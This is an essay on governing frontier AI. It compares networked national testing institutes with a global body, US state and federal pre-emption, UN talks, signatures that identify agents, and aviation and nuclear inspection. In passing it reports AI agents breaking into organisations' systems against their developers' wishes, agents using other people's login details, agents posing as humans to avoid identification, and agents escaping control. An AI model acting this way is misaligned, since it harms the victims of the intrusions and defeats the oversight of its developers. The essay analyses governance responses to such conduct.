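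### National institutes or a global body

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) recalls that the Morris worm led to many separate security incident response teams, which FIRST later connected, rather than to a world authority. He wants AI governance to follow the same order, with countries first building expertise close to the problem and then connecting it. He says it should not copy ICANN, the IETF or the response teams themselves, because AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

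In Komaitis's plan, national and regional institutes would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk involving a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would share methods and incident reports, accredit one another's security and gain controlled access to models. Without these institutes, he argues, governments will depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only networked cooperation can keep up with the technology.

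Komaitis was responding to a statement by political leaders that he says more than 30 countries had signed by October 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had 22 signatories at its launch on 21 September, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders ask for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
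2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

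The leaders' statement is milder than talk of a global overseer suggests. They commit only to exploring the new body, and they don't propose that it license models or stop a training run. They direct their demand for "mandatory" testing at companies but don't say who would compel a company that refused. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at the launch.

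The initiative's two founders favor something stronger. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, also prefers that model and would put the body inside the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it carries the UN's name.

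Komaitis's disagreement with the leaders is therefore narrow. He calls the testing and evaluation they ask for "essential" and says only that the new institution "deserves more thought". His own plan includes much of their second request.

The history of security response supports him on sharing warnings, but it doesn't show how institutes would get access to AI models. A response team can usually examine a suspect program because it has a copy. The most capable AI models run on their developers' servers, so an institute sees only what the developer allows. METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI, at OpenAI's invitation. If twenty institutes all depend on invitations, connecting them would spread knowledge but add little to it. At least one member needs the legal power to demand access, as the European Commission has had since August. That member also needs permission to tell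 the others what it finds.

Making tests more comparable can also make them less thorough. Suppose an institute's tests have a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. If ten institutes used unrelated methods, the chance that at least one would find it would be 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10), but if they all ran an identical test, it would still be only 30 per cent. So it makes sense for institutes to agree on how to report results and protect models, but to keep some of their tests different.

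Testing before release would not have prevented the break-ins that alarmed the leaders, because those happened during tests. Testers, including government institutes, need rules for their own laboratories too.

Some cooperation has followed. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the document lacked force, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). On 12 November Britain and Norway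 agreed that their AI institutes would share good practice in testing. Their agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks negotiators are focusing on the wrong solution. He told a news agency, quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a world treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their laws on AI and hacking. He would threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. Meta's response to the threat of fines in Taiwan partly supports his view. But hacking laws usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks into a system against its developer's wishes.

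### State experiments and one national rule

In Issues in Science and Technology, Coyne fears that federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, will end the debate about AI too early, as she argues it did for spam. CAN-SPAM overrode most of the states' anti-spam rules at once, which the legal scholar Roger Ford said had "cut off the states' ability to experiment". The campaigners dispersed, and Congress has passed no other major law on email spam. Coyne points out that OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce both complain of a "patchwork" of state rules, as the email marketers did.

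Spam regulation gives her argument only limited support. CAN-SPAM displaced California's consent rule before that rule could take effect, so nobody knows whether California's rule would have worked better than Europe's similar one.

Laws about stolen data are better evidence for letting states experiment. In 2003 California began to require organisations to tell people when their personal information had been stolen. Other states copied the rule at different times, and by 2018 all fifty had one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. The effect is small, but they could measure it by comparing states that had acted with states that had not, which a single federal law would have made impossible. The laws also address a problem similar to one exposed in 2026, when several organisations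 did not know that an AI agent had been inside their computers. A state could require developers to tell the victim as well as the government.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers also worries that small firms will leave states where compliance is too difficult. Since a developer normally sells one model everywhere, a large state's rules may also affect people who cannot vote there.

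CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on an assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

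The worry about small firms hardly applies to rules for the most capable models. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that number. A company that can pay for this can also pay lawyers in several states. A shop that uses a chatbot would have much more trouble if each of the fifty states defined "AI product" differently.

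By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". The order remains in force but cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. It also reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled.

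Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had reported on their earlier draft. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave alone state laws on matters such as child protection. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

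On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which states could keep stricter rules. California now gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. If Congress chose seven days and made the federal rule a ceiling, as CAN-SPAM mostly was, New York would lose its shorter deadline. If the rule were a floor, New York would keep its 72 hours and Californian developers would have to report within seven days. Judges would find it harder to decide which rule was stricter if a state demanded faster reports but only about deaths, while the federal rule covered every break-in.

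The politics have shifted towards a federal floor, a national minimum that states can exceed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that states may still move faster than Congress. President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A floor would fit the internet's record better than a ceiling on state rules, because it would apply everywhere and still let states find out whether stricter rules work.

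### What UN talks can do

The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It shared the venue with the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a process that began in 2003 to spread the benefits of the internet. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Kakkar, Pielemeier and Hickok, 2026) suggests lessons from WSIS for the new Dialogue.

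Kakkar and colleagues credit the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) with admitting companies, engineers and campaigners as well as governments, and with tying internet policy to the needs of poorer countries. WSIS considered access to include cost, skills and content in local languages as well as cables. By contrast, they note that the first AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, were small and dominated by rich governments and technology firms. They also think WSIS was wise to avoid a global treaty and to leave technical standards to other bodies. Its main creation, the Internet Governance Forum, makes no binding decisions. They concede that critics have long faulted WSIS for producing few tangible results and little accountability.

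Facebook's failures in moderating Arabic and Burmese posts support the advice on participation. Developers that test their models mainly in English could make the same mistakes.

The advice against treaties holds for protocols, which engineers agreed on without one, but it holds less well for crime. In 2001 the Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention, whose members must outlaw hacking and preserve electronic evidence when another member asks. More than 70 countries have joined. The convention has made investigations easier, but criminals still have refuges because Russia and China have not joined. A treaty about AI incidents might also lack some countries and still be useful. Australia would have benefited from a promise of prompt notice from the country where the agent's developer was based.

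### Giving agents an identity

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, argued in 2026 that AI agents should be identifiable and that somebody should be accountable for them. The early internet was weak on both points, and engineers later had to add sender checks to email.

An AI agent could sign each request to a website much as a mail server signs a message, and the site could check the signature before answering. The IETF has a working group on signatures for automated visitors. If an agent misbehaved, the site's owner would know whom to contact, whereas Hugging Face needed nine days to learn whose agents had attacked it.

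As with email, a valid signature would not prove that the sender was honest. Identification also has to lead to somebody who can pay or be punished if it is to help the victim.

Signatures are also harder to require of agents than of email. Mail providers can reject all unsigned messages because every legitimate bulk sender can sign, but ordinary people browse websites without signing anything. An agent trying to avoid identification could therefore pose as a person, and OpenAI's agents had already used other people's login details. A site could prevent this by making human visitors identify themselves too, but that would greatly reduce their privacy. Signatures would therefore help most with agents whose owners mean them to behave, and on sites that already know their users, such as banks and software repositories. For agents that escape, the developer's own records would matter more.

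### Precedents that rely on inspection

Aviation regulators approve a product before anyone may sell it. An aircraft maker must show, for example, that a wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. After a crash, investigators with legal powers establish the cause, and the regulator can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all. From 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person.

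This fits AI agents that companies sell widely and run on their own servers. Their failures are frequent enough to study, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model everywhere at once. Compulsory investigation would also supply what METR lacked at OpenAI. Approval before sale is harder to copy, because there is no agreed test of an agent's behaviour equivalent to the wing test. Regulators can also rely too much on the maker. American regulators delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

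Nuclear inspection works largely by accounting. Inspectors add what a plant received to what it had at the start, subtract what it sent out, and compare the result with what is there. If a plant began with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 300, sent out 280 and now holds 518, then 2 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

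Nuclear-style inspection cannot detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. It could work for chips, which are physical and countable, and therefore for the data centres that train the largest models. This makes it suited to dangers that depend on very large training runs, including the possible loss of control over a far more capable system. It would do little about a finished model on a private computer.

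Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that an agreement will come quickly. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002. Inspection has still made secret programmes harder to run, but it needs the consent of the states that have the technology. Neither the United States nor China had signed the September call when it was launched.

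Neither precedent would help much against AI-written spam or cloned voices. Even if a government licensed every large model, a swindler could still use a licensed one to write a legitimate-looking letter. Mail filters, payment checks and refunds are better suited to those harms. For biological attacks, inspectors could visit AI companies to check whether a model's safeguards work. Older controls on laboratories and dangerous materials would still apply to an attacker who used a model the inspectors had never seen.
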